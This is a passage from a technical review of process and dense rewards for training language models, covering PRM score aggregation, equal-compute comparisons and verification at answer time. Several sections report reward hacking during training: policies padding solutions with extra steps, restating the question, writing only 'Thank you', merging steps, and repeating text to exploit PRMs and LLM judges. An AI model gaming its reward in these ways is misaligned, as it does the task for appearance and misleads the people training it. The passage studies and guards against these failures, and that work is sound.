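The method is also less safe than potential-based shaping, because the update credits each step only with its own change in the prover's chance of success. If the prover can finish an approach that the policy can't, the policy may learn to favour that approach anyway. If the changes were summed over a whole solution, they would cancel, and by the advantage theorem described earlier the best policy would be unaffected. Setlur and colleagues' analysis requires that the two models' estimates of which steps are good not differ too much. When the researchers rewarded a strong prover's chance of success instead of the change in it, the policies learned only to rephrase the question, since a strong prover can still solve a problem after any number of restatements.

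### Capping what a solution can earn

Other remedies keep the PRM's correctness scores and limit what a policy can gain from them. Gao and colleagues proposed two in 2024. *Clipping* subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

clipped score = min(score − η, 0)

A good step then gets zero reward, and a bad step gets a negative one. *Differencing*, called Delta in the paper, gives each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets only the outcome reward. From any earlier step onwards, the score-based rewards add up to that step's own score, so later filler can't increase the total.

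Cheng and colleagues' method, PURE, values a solution by its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst score as its credit, and the steps after it get zero. In code this takes one extra line, which multiplies each score by a weight:

weight = exp(−score/T) / sum of exp(−score/T) over all steps

With a small T (they used 0.1), nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score, so the usual summation gives almost the right result. In the rollout with three planning steps, even the milder setting T = 1 changed the first step's credit from 2.54 to −0.14 and put the largest penalty, −0.32, on the first wrong step.

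Here are the totals for the pen solutions, leaving out the outcome reward:

| Rule for combining scores | Right, 5 steps | Wrong, 5 steps | Wrong, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.86 | 3.02 | 12.52 |
| Average | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Clipping, η = 0.9 | 0 | −1.70 | −1.70 |
| Differencing | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Worst step | 0.97 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

The last three rules remove the incentive for padding, but they don't make the PRM's scores more accurate, so a policy can still gain reward from individual steps that the PRM overrates.

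Clipping and differencing together prevented the collapse in Gao and colleagues' runs and brought the 1.5B model to 31.4%, compared with 30.6% for the outcome reward alone. Across six models, the average gain over the outcome reward was about 0.4 points when the model always chose its most probable token and 1.2 points when it sampled. Gains this small gave little reason to use a PRM.

PURE's results were better. Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 49.3 over five benchmarks with the PRM alone, 48.3 with an outcome reward on all 8,000 training problems, and 53.3 with the PRM plus known answers for 800 problems. Nearly all of the combination's 5-point lead over the outcome reward comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems, where it scored 82.5 against 60.0. On the other four benchmarks, it led by an average of 0.6 points. It also led on two other base models, by 3.8 and 2.7 points overall, so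 the advantage is probably real but smaller than 5 points.

The worst-step rule discourages extra steps, which a sum encourages, because each added step can lower the minimum but never raise it. In every run that used the PRM alone, the policy eventually wrote only "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or nothing. In the main run this happened at training step 270. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without access to what follows, so it gives a polite opening line a high score even when that line is the whole answer. Using known answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

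Even with a careful rule, the choice of baseline can lead to the wrong behaviour. Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step score of the other rollouts from the score of every step. Solutions with more steps therefore lost more in total, and the policy learned to write its whole solution without a blank line, which the software counted as one step. The WebShop agent also learned to browse without buying because of a badly chosen baseline.

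In *TDRM*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) give up step-by-step rewards for stability. They train the PRM to score neighbouring steps more consistently, then give GRPO a single reward per rollout, a weighted average of the PRM's score and the outcome reward. They report that training on 2,500 problems matched the results other methods needed 50,100 problems to reach.

No rule for combining scores helps if the scores are uninformative. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to score steps with an LLM judge, rules that checked intermediate values, and measures of the policy's uncertainty, along with several ways of dividing the text into steps. None gave a useful learning signal on either of the two datasets tested, at any of three model sizes.

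### A judge that passed its test and failed in training

A developer can avoid adding up scores by asking a judge only which of two attempts is better. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (Yu, 2026) tested this with a small network that controls a simulated lunar lander, not with a language model.

Groups of eight landers start from the same position. Every 20 time steps, the judge, a small Google model (gemini-3.5-flash-lite), reads a description of what each lander still in flight did from that point on, and ranks them. An action's advantage is its average result against the others, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In a separate test, ranking was 7 to 10 points more accurate than giving marks out of ten, partly because the marks bunched together. A stronger judge gave 731 of 2,046 descriptions a 9, and half of all pairs tied.

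Yu wanted the craft to land on the left half of the landing pad, which the simulator's reward does not require. Before training, the judge preferred the left landing in 98% of left-versus-right pairs. But during training, the craft crashed in every episode of all five runs.

The calibration had covered only successful landings, and an untrained policy doesn't land. Nearly all the early comparisons were between two crashes, and the descriptions left out speed and whether the legs had touched the ground, so the judge couldn't tell a near-landing from a high-speed impact. Yu added those details and ran the experiment again. These are the results at the end of training, in per cent:

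| Training signal | Landed | Crashed | Finished on the left, if not crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward, with PPO | 81 | 5 | 52 |
| Judge, first descriptions | 0 | 100 | – |
| Judge, fuller descriptions | 27 | 30 | 99 |
| Oracle comparisons | 92 | 2 | 80 |

The oracle ranks the landers by the true objective. With the fuller descriptions, the policy learned the new requirement from the judge's feedback in all five runs but did not learn to land reliably, and 43% of episodes ran out of time. The 27% landing rate is a rough figure because the rate varied so much between runs.

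The fuller descriptions raised the judge's accuracy only from 74% to 78% on clearly different crashes, and its accuracy on nearly equal crashes stayed close to chance, at 53%. Small changes in measured accuracy can evidently accompany large changes in behaviour. In another of Yu's experiments, artificial errors on near-ties lowered the average score only from 262 to 258, while a similar share of errors on random pairs lowered it to 70. Errors on near-ties presumably do this little harm only when each batch contains enough clear pairs, which a policy that always crashes doesn't provide.

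The equivalent precaution for a language model is to calibrate the judge on rollouts from the untrained policy, including pairs in which both rollouts failed, and to repeat this with fresh rollouts during training.

### What to watch during training

The most useful warning sign is a growing gap between the step scores and the outcome, like the 25-point gap between CUAJudge and the automatic check. When PURE's PRM-only run failed at step 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply. Cheng and colleagues saw this because they logged the outcome check even in runs that didn't train on it. A developer with answers for even a few hundred problems should do the same.

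Step count and length need both upper and lower limits. Both rose steeply in Gao and colleagues' runs as the policy padded its work, while PURE's failures ended with the policy writing one step or none. Tokens per step should be plotted on the same chart, because a policy that stops separating steps with blank lines may write as much as before even though its step count falls.

Repetition is most dangerous in rollouts that the check accepts. Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's scores in one run and tracked how repetitive each rollout was and what share of rollouts hit the length limit. Up to step 360, wrong answers were longer and more repetitive than right ones, with no ill effect. At step 361, long and repetitive rollouts with correct answers began to appear, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Giving these rollouts a reward of zero didn't help much, because the policy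 switched to repeating itself in near-synonyms, which the measure didn't detect. With only five updates between the first sign and the collapse, the software has to monitor every update and stop the run automatically, and it needs a recent checkpoint to restore.

A rise in the size of the updates may be another sign that the policy is exploiting its judge. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a model with half a billion parameters on grade-school problems, using a small LLM judge that was given the answers. The gradient norm, which measures how strongly a batch pushes on the model's parameters, rose when the policy began to exploit the judge and true accuracy collapsed. Penalising large gradients prevented the collapse.

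Measuring a scorer's accuracy on a test set can miss errors that the policy learns to exploit. In one of Yu's experiments with other simulated tasks, a learned model supplied the advantages directly. The policy improved for about 1.2 million time steps and then got steadily worse, while the model's accuracy at comparing states stayed at about 67%. The policy was exploiting errors in how the model rated actions, which the test did not measure.

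## Comparing the signals at equal compute

Even a dense reward that avoids all of these failures can waste compute, because the same GPUs could have generated and trained on more ordinary rollouts. Most papers compare methods after the same number of updates, so they don't account for this alternative. In November 2026, Singh and colleagues published comparisons at equal compute budgets from 1,668 training runs on six small models. The project took 1,468 GPU-hours, or about $4,400 at the rental price assumed earlier, so many developers could afford to run a smaller version before committing to a dense signal.

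### Setting up a fair test

A fair test fixes two budgets: the number of tokens the policy generates, including continuations that are scored and discarded, and the GPU-hours used for generation, scoring and updates. Methods can rank differently on the two because the policy never trains on the discarded continuations. A judge run by an outside provider uses neither budget, so its fees have to be added to the total separately.

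Singh and colleagues gave every method the same number of tokens, enough for about 50 updates with the reward that used the most tokens per update. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, their main model for testing dense rewards, this came to 12.25 million tokens. Each update used eight rollouts for each of eight MATH problems. Once a run had used all its tokens, they measured accuracy on 200 other problems, sampling eight solutions to each. They didn't pick each run's best checkpoint, which would tend to favour the method whose accuracy fluctuated most.

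A random seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the prompts, and two runs of one method with different seeds can easily differ by a point or more. The researchers therefore gave competing methods the same seeds and averaged the differences between the methods. They also wrote down their main comparisons before starting the runs, so they couldn't pick the most favorable ones afterwards.

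The comparison needs a well-tuned baseline. On one of the six models, doubling the learning rate raised ordinary GRPO's score by 1.9 points, more than many new methods gain. The outcome check can also distort a comparison. The default check in these experiments accepted the last number in a solution if the policy had not boxed its answer, and some runs gradually stopped using boxes. A stricter check prevented this without lowering accuracy.

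The result at equal updates is still worth publishing because it shows whether the signal improves an update at all. The equal-compute results then show whether that improvement justifies the compute the signal uses.

### Monte Carlo rewards against ordinary GRPO

The main dense reward in these experiments was a Monte Carlo estimate. The software cut each solution at five fixed points, sampled k continuations from each cut, and credited each of the six segments with the change in success rate from start to end. It then added this credit to the GRPO advantage.

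With k = 4, the dense reward led ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after 50 updates. But continuations took up 91% of the generated tokens, as the cost formula predicts, so those 50 updates used the whole budget. Ordinary GRPO made 584 updates with the same tokens and finished 14.3 points ahead. A repeat with twelve new seeds gave these results, with gaps in percentage points relative to ordinary GRPO:

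| Training signal | Tokens used for continuations | Updates | Final accuracy | Gap at equal tokens | Gap at equal training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 0% | 599 | 41.2% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo, k = 1 | 70% | 163 | 34.3% | −6.8 | −2.2 |
| Monte Carlo, k = 2 | 83% | 92 | 29.9% | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| Monte Carlo, k = 4 | 91% | 50 | 26.3% | −14.9 | −7.8 |

The untrained model scored about 22%. With the same number of tokens, ordinary GRPO raised that score by 19 points, while the dense reward that used the most tokens per update raised it by only 4. The gap is smaller at equal training time because continuations take less time per token. The published times imply about 10 seconds per update with k = 4 and less than 3 seconds without continuations. A dense update therefore had to improve the model as much as nearly four ordinary updates to match ordinary GRPO at equal time, and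 as much as about eleven to match it at equal tokens.

Using fewer continuations per cut reduced compute and did little harm to the signal. At equal updates, training with k = 1, 2 and 4 continuations beat ordinary GRPO by 1.4, 1.8 and 1.0 points, so one continuation was about as useful as four. The deficit at equal tokens also appeared on three sizes of Qwen3 (8.0 to 10.0 points) and in training on GSM8K (9.8 points).

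A further experiment raised the limit on solution length from 380 to 768 tokens and trained with the dense rewards for as long as ordinary GRPO took to use its token budget. The k = 4 reward finished 3.3 points behind ordinary GRPO. The k = 1 reward finished 1.1 points behind, which could be chance, and caught up after 25% more time. Another version also trained on the continuations instead of discarding them. It finished 5.2 points behind because training on so much extra text lengthened each update from 6 seconds to 45.

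### A critic that needs no continuations

Singh and colleagues also tried predicting the success rate at each cut instead of measuring it. Their *critic* is a simple regression on the policy's internal numbers at that point in the solution, and they refit it on earlier rollouts at each update. It resembles PPO's value model but takes much less compute.

Before training began, the critic's forecasts explained about a quarter of the variation in success rates between cuts, whereas four continuations explained nearly nine-tenths. Even so, using the critic worked far better than the Monte Carlo reward at equal tokens. Crediting each segment with the change in the forecast left accuracy 0.4 points below ordinary GRPO, and using the forecast as a baseline put it 0.7 points above, averaged over 24 seeds. The 0.7-point lead appeared only at the final measurement. Computing the forecasts and refitting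 the critic increased training time by almost a quarter. At equal time, both versions trailed ordinary GRPO, the first by 1.2 points and the second by 0.7.

### What a gradient test can predict

Training dozens of models to test a reward is slow, so researchers sometimes compute the update the reward would produce on a fixed batch and compare its direction with an estimate of the direction that raises accuracy fastest. They measure the similarity with a cosine, which is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Singh and colleagues first removed from both directions anything that reweighting whole rollouts could achieve, so that the cosine would measure only what the dense part of the reward adds.

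The Monte Carlo reward passed easily, with a cosine of 0.84. When the researchers shuffled its scores among the segments of each rollout, the cosine fell to −0.01. A PRIME-style reward also got −0.01, but this is only weak evidence against PRIME, because the researchers computed the log ratio from the policy itself rather than from a separately trained PRM.

A good direction did not guarantee good training. In a separate experiment with 32 updates per run, Singh and colleagues varied the weight α in

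credit = A + αw

With α at 1 or below, accuracy stayed within 3 points of ordinary GRPO. A larger α widens the differences between steps, but with α = 5 accuracy fell by 12.4 points. The cosine stayed above 0.96 throughout, but the policy's choices became much more random, and the policy moved about 30 times as far from its starting point as in the low-α runs. The researchers suspect that the policy was over-optimising the reward.

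A second kind of gradient test accounts for noise as well as direction:

efficiency = (average of u · h)² / average of |u|²

Here u is the update and h is the estimated best direction, so random variation in u increases the denominator and lowers the score. By this measure, the k = 4 reward was 1.56 times as efficient as ordinary GRPO per update, but 0.145 times as efficient per generated token. The test's ranking of k = 1, 2 and 4 matched the results of later training.

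The test was less reliable about the size of the effect. If a reward with efficiency e needs 1/e times as many tokens as ordinary GRPO to reach the same accuracy, the two versions of the critic should have led by an average of 2.0 and 0.9 points during training, but they led by 0.2 and 0.0. Across all five rewards, this calculation overestimated accuracy by 0.8 to 1.8 points, so a developer can use the test to discard bad candidates but not to confirm a small gain.

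### Choosing better prompts instead

The same compute can be used to choose which problems to train on. Singh and colleagues tested a filter that draws 24 candidate prompts for each update and predicts the policy's chance of success on each one with a regression like the critic's. It keeps the six with predictions closest to one half, plus two chosen at random. The policy processes every candidate prompt but generates responses only for the ones the filter keeps.

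At equal tokens, the filter added 1.7 points on Qwen3-0.6B and 0.8 points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over 54 and 60 seeds. At equal training time, the gains were 1.0 and 0.5 points. The gains also held on 1,543 previously unused MATH problems. Picking eight of the same 24 candidates at random gave no clear gain, so the improvement came from the choice of prompts. A method that generates whole groups first and then discards the uniform ones lost 1.8 points, because it had already used compute to generate the rejected rollouts.

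The average difficulty of the candidate problems predicted where the filter worked better than the reduction in uniform groups did. The filter raised the share of mixed groups by 8 to 19 percentage points in every setting, but four of the six models showed no significant gain on the standard set of problems. If the policy fails on most candidates, choosing those with success rates near one half moves training towards easier problems. If it succeeds on most of them, the same filter moves training towards harder ones. Five of six tests planned in advance agreed with the predictions based on average difficulty, but the predicted gain did not appear on Llama-3.2-1B. When the researchers aimed the filter at a success rate of one quarter, the gain disappeared on both models.

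The filter mostly speeds up early training. On Qwen3-0.6B, in runs with the stricter check, its lead shrank from 1.9 points to 0.5 when training continued to twice the budget. Doubling the learning rate of ordinary GRPO worked as well as the filter on this model. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, ordinary GRPO came within half a point of the filter when the learning rate started at twice the usual value and fell to zero. A developer should try such adjustments before adding a scorer, since they require almost no extra compute.

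### How far these results extend

The equal-budget runs used models with at most 4 billion parameters, trained on math problems with numeric answers and solutions of at most 768 tokens. In a 43-run sweep on the larger Qwen2.5-7B, no dense-reward setting beat the average gain from outcome rewards, but that sweep compared runs at equal numbers of updates rather than equal compute.

Part of the 14.3-point deficit also comes from the short length limit. The 380-token limit cut off 73% of the untrained model's solutions, so every run had to learn to finish within it. Ordinary GRPO made twelve times as many updates as the k = 4 run, and by the end 22% of its solutions were still cut off, compared with 67% for the k = 4 reward. When the limit was 768 tokens, the deficit at equal tokens fell to 6.6 points.

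The equal-budget runs cover Monte Carlo rewards and small critics, but no PRM trained on step labels and no LLM judge, which is the biggest gap for a developer choosing between signals. The Monte Carlo versions also simplify published methods, several of which cut responses at different points or use more continuations.

### VinePPO's faster training

In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) found that sampling continuations could improve training enough to make up for the compute it used. They replaced PPO's value model with nine continuations from the end of every reasoning step and used the change in success rate as the step's advantage. They kept everything else the same, including settings they had tuned for PPO.

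The new version overtook PPO's best accuracy on MATH with fewer updates and in less time. DeepSeekMath, with 7 billion parameters, needed 2.8 times fewer updates and 1.51 times less time. RhoMath, with 1.1 billion parameters, needed 9 times fewer updates and 3.0 times less time. These times include generating the continuations, which made each update up to twice as slow on DeepSeekMath and up to five times as slow on RhoMath.

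PPO was a weak baseline for credit assignment. When Kazemnejad and colleagues used its value model to pick the best of five sampled next steps, it did little better than chance for most of the training. PPO also has to train that value model. By the operation counts used earlier, a value model as large as the policy roughly doubles the arithmetic per token compared with GRPO. VinePPO was more accurate than GRPO when both had the same number of rollouts, but VinePPO's continuations weren't counted. Its time savings were measured against PPO, so they don't show that VinePPO would beat GRPO with the same GPU-hours.

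Singh and colleagues made a closer comparison with a VinePPO-style reward, which ended 1.1 points below ordinary GRPO at equal time. They used fixed cuts and a different training recipe, so this isn't a replication either.

The two papers also differ on the number of continuations. For RhoMath, nine per step gave higher accuracy than three or one, and those runs reached a given accuracy sooner even though each update took longer. One probable reason is that VinePPO relies entirely on the estimated changes, so noise in them directly affects the update. Singh and colleagues added their estimates to the ordinary advantage, and sampling noise accounted for only about 4% of the average squared size of the k = 4 update.

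VinePPO also had higher accuracy on the test problems than the other methods at any given accuracy on the training problems, an advantage that a comparison at equal compute doesn't measure. A developer with plenty of GPUs but few good problems might accept slower training in return.

### Partial credit on grade-school problems

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with GRPO and compared five mixtures of process and outcome reward:

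| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The ten-point lead for process reward alone is large, but this process reward isn't dense in the sense used here. The software compares the calculations in a rollout with those in GSM8K's worked solution and returns the share that match. Each rollout still gets a single score, so the experiment tests partial credit.

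The scorer is a few lines of code and takes almost no compute to run. The labels took more effort because they rely on worked solutions written by people, and the paper doesn't count that work. It also doesn't test the obvious alternative of training on those solutions directly. All the runs had 580 updates with five rollouts per prompt, but the process-only policy wrote longer solutions, so it probably used more tokens.

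The reasoning did not improve along with the answers. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-only policy's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for outcome-only and 56% for the untrained model. The paper's abstract describes the process-only solutions as more valid and closer to the reference length, but its table shows the opposite. The 0.1 mixture scored below the settings on either side of it in the table. Palandye and colleagues attribute this to conflicting signals, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it.

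Other researchers have seen training collapse when they used process rewards alone. *PRPO* (2026) attributes this to fluctuations in the step scores, which can push the update in conflicting directions. To prevent collapse, it shifts the step advantages by the outcome advantage. The GSM8K runs may have avoided the problem because they used a single score per rollout, which can't create conflicts between steps.

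### Search agents that learn from better searches

*Process vs. Outcome Reward* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim about data efficiency. Its method, ReasonRAG, trains a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After training on about 5,000 questions, the model gave exactly the right answer 34.4% of the time, averaged over five benchmarks. Search-R1, an agent trained on outcomes alone, scored 32.8% after training on 90,000.

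ReasonRAG gets its step scores before training starts. GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, explores a tree of possible searches for each question. The score of a partial search is the average, over ways of finishing it, of

v × a^n

where v measures how well the final answer matches the right one, n is the number of steps and a is a number no greater than 1. If a is 0.9, a right answer scores 0.73 after three steps and 0.59 after five, so shorter searches do better. Finishing every partial search would be slow, so a judge prompt that includes the right answer estimates v during the exploration. The software then pairs up alternative next steps, and the policy learns through DPO to prefer the one with the higher score.

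On four A100 GPUs, ReasonRAG reached higher accuracy than Search-R1 in fewer GPU-hours. But those hours exclude the labelling done with GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's machines, and the paper doesn't add GPT-4o's fees to the comparison. The figure of 5,000 questions also understates the labelling work, because the researchers started with 9,000 questions and kept the 4,603 that yielded useful pairs.

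The two agents also trained on different material. ReasonRAG's questions came from three of the five benchmarks, while the Search-R1 model had trained on HotpotQA, one of the five, and on another collection. An experiment with the same 7B model and closely matched questions removes this problem:

| Training | Average exact match |
|---|---|
| None | 22.0% |
| Imitating the preferred steps | 23.9% |
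| Outcome reward, 5,000 questions | 21.3% |
| Outcome reward, 10,000 questions | 32.0% |
| Step preferences, 5,000 questions | 34.5% |

With 5,000 questions, the outcome-only run learned nothing useful overall, so step preferences had a very large advantage. Adding another 5,000 questions removed most of that advantage. When checked questions are cheap and GPT-4o is expensive, doubling the number of questions could easily be the better use of money.

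The rows differ in the source of the searches as well as the density of the feedback. The step-preference policy learned from GPT-4o's searches, while the outcome-only policy had to discover good searches by itself. The poor result from imitation suggests that access to GPT-4o's searches wasn't enough on its own. A cleaner test of density would use DPO to train on pairs of complete GPT-4o searches labeled only by outcome.

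These are the costs that each favourable comparison included:

| Study | Labels | Scorer | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO | needs only final answers | no separate scorer | continuations included in time, but no equal-token comparison |
| GSM8K reward mix | worked solutions not counted | negligible cost | not matched |
| ReasonRAG | GPT-4o's search not counted | judge calls not counted | not matched |

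### Why the results disagree

The compute used for each score has a demonstrated effect. In the experiments by Singh and colleagues, the deficit shrank as the number of continuations fell, with the model, problems and seeds unchanged. The critic's result also supports this, since its scores were much less accurate and it still finished more than 10 points ahead of the k = 4 reward at equal tokens. Scoring compute explains the losses, but not the lack of a large gain when scoring took almost no compute. Even at equal updates, none of the leads in the equal-budget studies reached 2 points.

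We can infer break-even points for other scorers from the earlier price example, in which an update with an outcome check costs about 9 cents. A 7B PRM raises that by 17%, so it would recover its running cost if it saved one update in seven. A small judge called once per rollout would have to save about two in five. Calling the large judge once per rollout makes an update about 60 times as expensive. No speedup in these studies comes close to justifying that unless the judge also leads to a better final model.

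PRIME, Jev and on-policy distillation fit this pattern, since their scores took little compute relative to the gains. VinePPO fits less well, because it finished sooner than PPO even though its updates were several times slower.

*Episode length* is a plausible explanation, but no experiment has isolated its effect. Jev helped more in ALFWorld than in WebShop, where episodes are shorter, but the two tasks differ in many other ways, and the judge for search agents in CW-GRPO improved results by only 1.5 points. Singh and colleagues found a smaller deficit with 768-token solutions, but this doesn't settle the matter because the longer limit also cut off far fewer solutions. Longer episodes also make Monte Carlo rewards require more compute if the developer samples continuations from every step.

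The evidence on starting success rates is also indirect. A dense reward should help most when ordinary GRPO produces many groups in which every attempt fails, and Jev did well when training started under those conditions. On the three Qwen3 models, the Monte Carlo deficit grew from 8.0 to 10.0 points as starting accuracy rose from 36% to 62%. This is the expected direction, but the models also differ in size, and with three seeds each, the differences could be due to chance.

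The source of the scores also matters when success is rare. If a policy succeeds 1% of the time, all 20 continuations from five cuts will fail in 82% of rollouts, assuming the cuts don't change its chances. A Monte Carlo reward then adds no information, whereas a PRM or judge might detect progress that never led to a success.

For *scorer quality*, there is direct evidence that better credit assignment can improve training. PPO and VinePPO differed only in how they estimated the value of a step, and the more accurate estimates produced the better policy. In ALFWorld, the crude rule that replaced Jev also did worse than plain GRPO, though in a single run. But a good scorer is hard to find for a new task. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* reports that even a plausible step reward was specific to one kind of problem, and that linear algebra and logical inference needed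 substantially different designs.

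## Using the same scorers when the finished model answers questions

A scorer that helps choose the finished model's answers adds a cost to every query, not just to one training run. In the earlier price example, the 7B PRM would add about $15 to a run of 1,000 updates. If the finished model then answered a million questions, with the PRM picking the best of 16 solutions to each, writing the solutions would cost about $5,300 and scoring them about $1,800. Writing one solution per question would cost $330. Replacing the PRM with one call to the large judge per solution would raise the scoring cost to $640,000.

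There is also usually no answer key. Tests can still check a program, and Lean can check a formal proof, but for most questions the cheapest alternative to a scorer is now *majority voting*, which means sampling several solutions and submitting the most common final answer. Several of the PRMs described earlier failed to beat majority voting, but it doesn't work for essays or software patches, because two good ones rarely match.

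### Selecting, searching and repairing

In *best-of-N selection*, the model writes N solutions, the scorer rates each one, and the software submits the one with the highest score. A PRM scores each step, so its scores must first be combined into a single number. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them in their selection test. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) also multiplies them for PRMs trained as classifiers, but uses the lowest step score for some other models. The choice may not matter much, since *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found only marginal differences between the product, the minimum, the average and the last score.

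A weighted vote combines selection and voting. In the version that *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes, the software adds up the scores of all solutions with the same answer and submits the answer with the largest total. Suppose three solutions to the pen problem end in $149, with scores of 0.04, 0.10 and 0.30, and two end in $138, with scores of 0.90 and 0.95. A plain vote returns $149, which is wrong, while best-of-five and the weighted vote (1.85 against 0.44) both return the correct answer, $138. If the PRM had scored one of the wrong solutions 0.97 instead of 0.30, best-of-five would also return $149, but the weighted vote would still return $138, by 1.85 to 1.11.

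*Step-guided search* uses the scorer before the solution is complete. The model writes N candidates for the next step, the scorer rates each one, the software adds the best one to the solution, and the process repeats (*Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers*, 2026). *Beam search* keeps several partial solutions instead of one. Tree searches can also look ahead before choosing a step, or go back to an earlier one (Wang, Wang and Nie, *Review of Inference-Time Scaling Strategies*, 2025).

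A scorer can also help repair a single solution. In tests of RoCo-PRM, the model rewrote the solution from its lowest-scoring step onwards.

For solutions of 4,000 tokens in 20 equal steps, the three uses cost:

| Use | Tokens written | Tokens read, with caching | Tokens read, without caching | Rounds of scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 16 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 64,000 | 1 |
| Search with 16 candidates per step | 64,000 | 64,000 | 672,000 | 20 |
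| One solution, repaired three times | 10,300 | 10,300 | 16,000 | 4 |

The last row assumes that the weakest step is equally likely to be anywhere in the solution.

Search generates as much text as selection, but it pauses for scoring 20 times while the user waits. Without caching, a 7B PRM would also spend more than three times as long reading as the model spends writing. However, search doesn't waste tokens finishing solutions that went wrong early. *Adaptive Uncertainty-Aware Tree Search for Robust Reasoning* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Snell and colleagues, in which a search adapted to each problem needed a quarter of the extra compute of best-of-N. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) describes a PRM that also estimates how reliable its scores are. The software uses that estimate to decide when to stop sampling and which uncertain partial solution to continue.

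Search also lets an agent reject a bad action before taking it. Best-of-N needs N complete attempts, which is impossible if the agent is changing a live database. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026), a judge chose among up to nine sampled actions at each step, and success rates on two agent benchmarks rose with the number of candidates.

### Solve again or verify?

Compute spent on checking solutions could pay for more solutions instead. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared the two options at equal compute. Their verifier reads a whole solution, writes out a check of it and ends with "Yes" or "No". It does this V times for each of S solutions, and the software submits the solution with the highest average score. The verifier is the same size as the model that writes the solutions, so the cost depends only on how much text each produces:

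C = S(1 + λV)

Here λ is the length of a verification divided by the length of a solution, and one unit of C is the compute for one solution. Voting has V = 0, so it uses S units of compute. The researchers used λ = 2 for verifiers they had fine-tuned and λ = 1 for prompted ones. The formula leaves out the tokens the verifier reads, which matter little when the verifier writes many checks of the same solution.

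Take λ = 2, a budget of 65 units and a problem that the model solves 20% of the time:

| Solutions | Verifications of each | Compute | Chance that at least one solution is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 0 | 65 × 1 | over 99.9% |
| 13 | 2 | 13 × 5 | 95% |
| 5 | 6 | 5 × 13 | 67% |
| 1 | 32 | 1 × 65 | 20% |

If the wrong answers are scattered, the right one will probably be the most common of the 65, and voting works better. But if 30% of solutions share the same wrong answer, extra samples make voting more certain to fail, while a good verifier can still pick out the right answer. Verification takes a lot of compute, because in most settings Singhi and colleagues needed at least 32 verifications per solution for good results. Thirteen solutions with 32 verifications each would take 845 units of compute.

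At a fixed number of solutions, verification looks like a bargain. With 32 verifications per solution, Llama-3.1-8B matched voting on MATH with a quarter as many solutions. Once the verifications count towards the budget, the result reverses:

| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
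| The same, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | nearly double |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned verifier, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| QwQ-32B, prompted, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |

On MATH, voting with the 8B model stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and only beyond that point did verification become a better use of compute. Verification helped most on the hardest problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%. The individual gains are uncertain because the MATH test had 128 problems and AIME 2025 has only 30, but the order was the same for every model. With the 8B model, a prompted verifier needed up to 16 times as much compute as the fine-tuned one to reach the same accuracy.

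When the compute budget C was large enough to include verification, the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verifications per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and verify each one about 2.5 times as often. For two other models, the best allocation leaned even more towards extra solutions.

A PRM that only outputs numbers has to beat a smaller vote. At the GPU speeds assumed earlier, scoring 16 solutions with a 7B PRM takes as long as writing five or six more, so the PRM should be compared with a vote among about 22 solutions. *TrajSelector* (2025) uses a scorer of only 0.6 billion parameters, so the vote it has to beat is smaller still.

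Recent comparisons of PRMs with voting have mixed results. *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that its PRM beat a vote among eight solutions on average over several logic benchmarks, though it often missed a correct solution when one was among the eight. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), choosing among five solutions with a PRM beat voting by 7.8 points on law-school admission questions, or six questions out of 77. All six were in logical reasoning, where most samples tended to make the same mistake. *MedPRMBench* (2026) found that a medical PRM slightly improved a vote among 64 solutions but was unreliable when it chose alone.

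### Scorers that reason before they score

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GenPRM*, trained a generative PRM that analyses each step, writes a short program to check it, runs the program and then gives a verdict. It can repeat this several times and average the results. These are F1 scores on ProcessBench:

| Scorer | Reasoning | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, trained on GenPRM's data | none | 60.0 |
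| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | none | 73.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | none | 78.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | one verification | 75.2 |
| GenPRM-7B | eight verifications | 80.5 |

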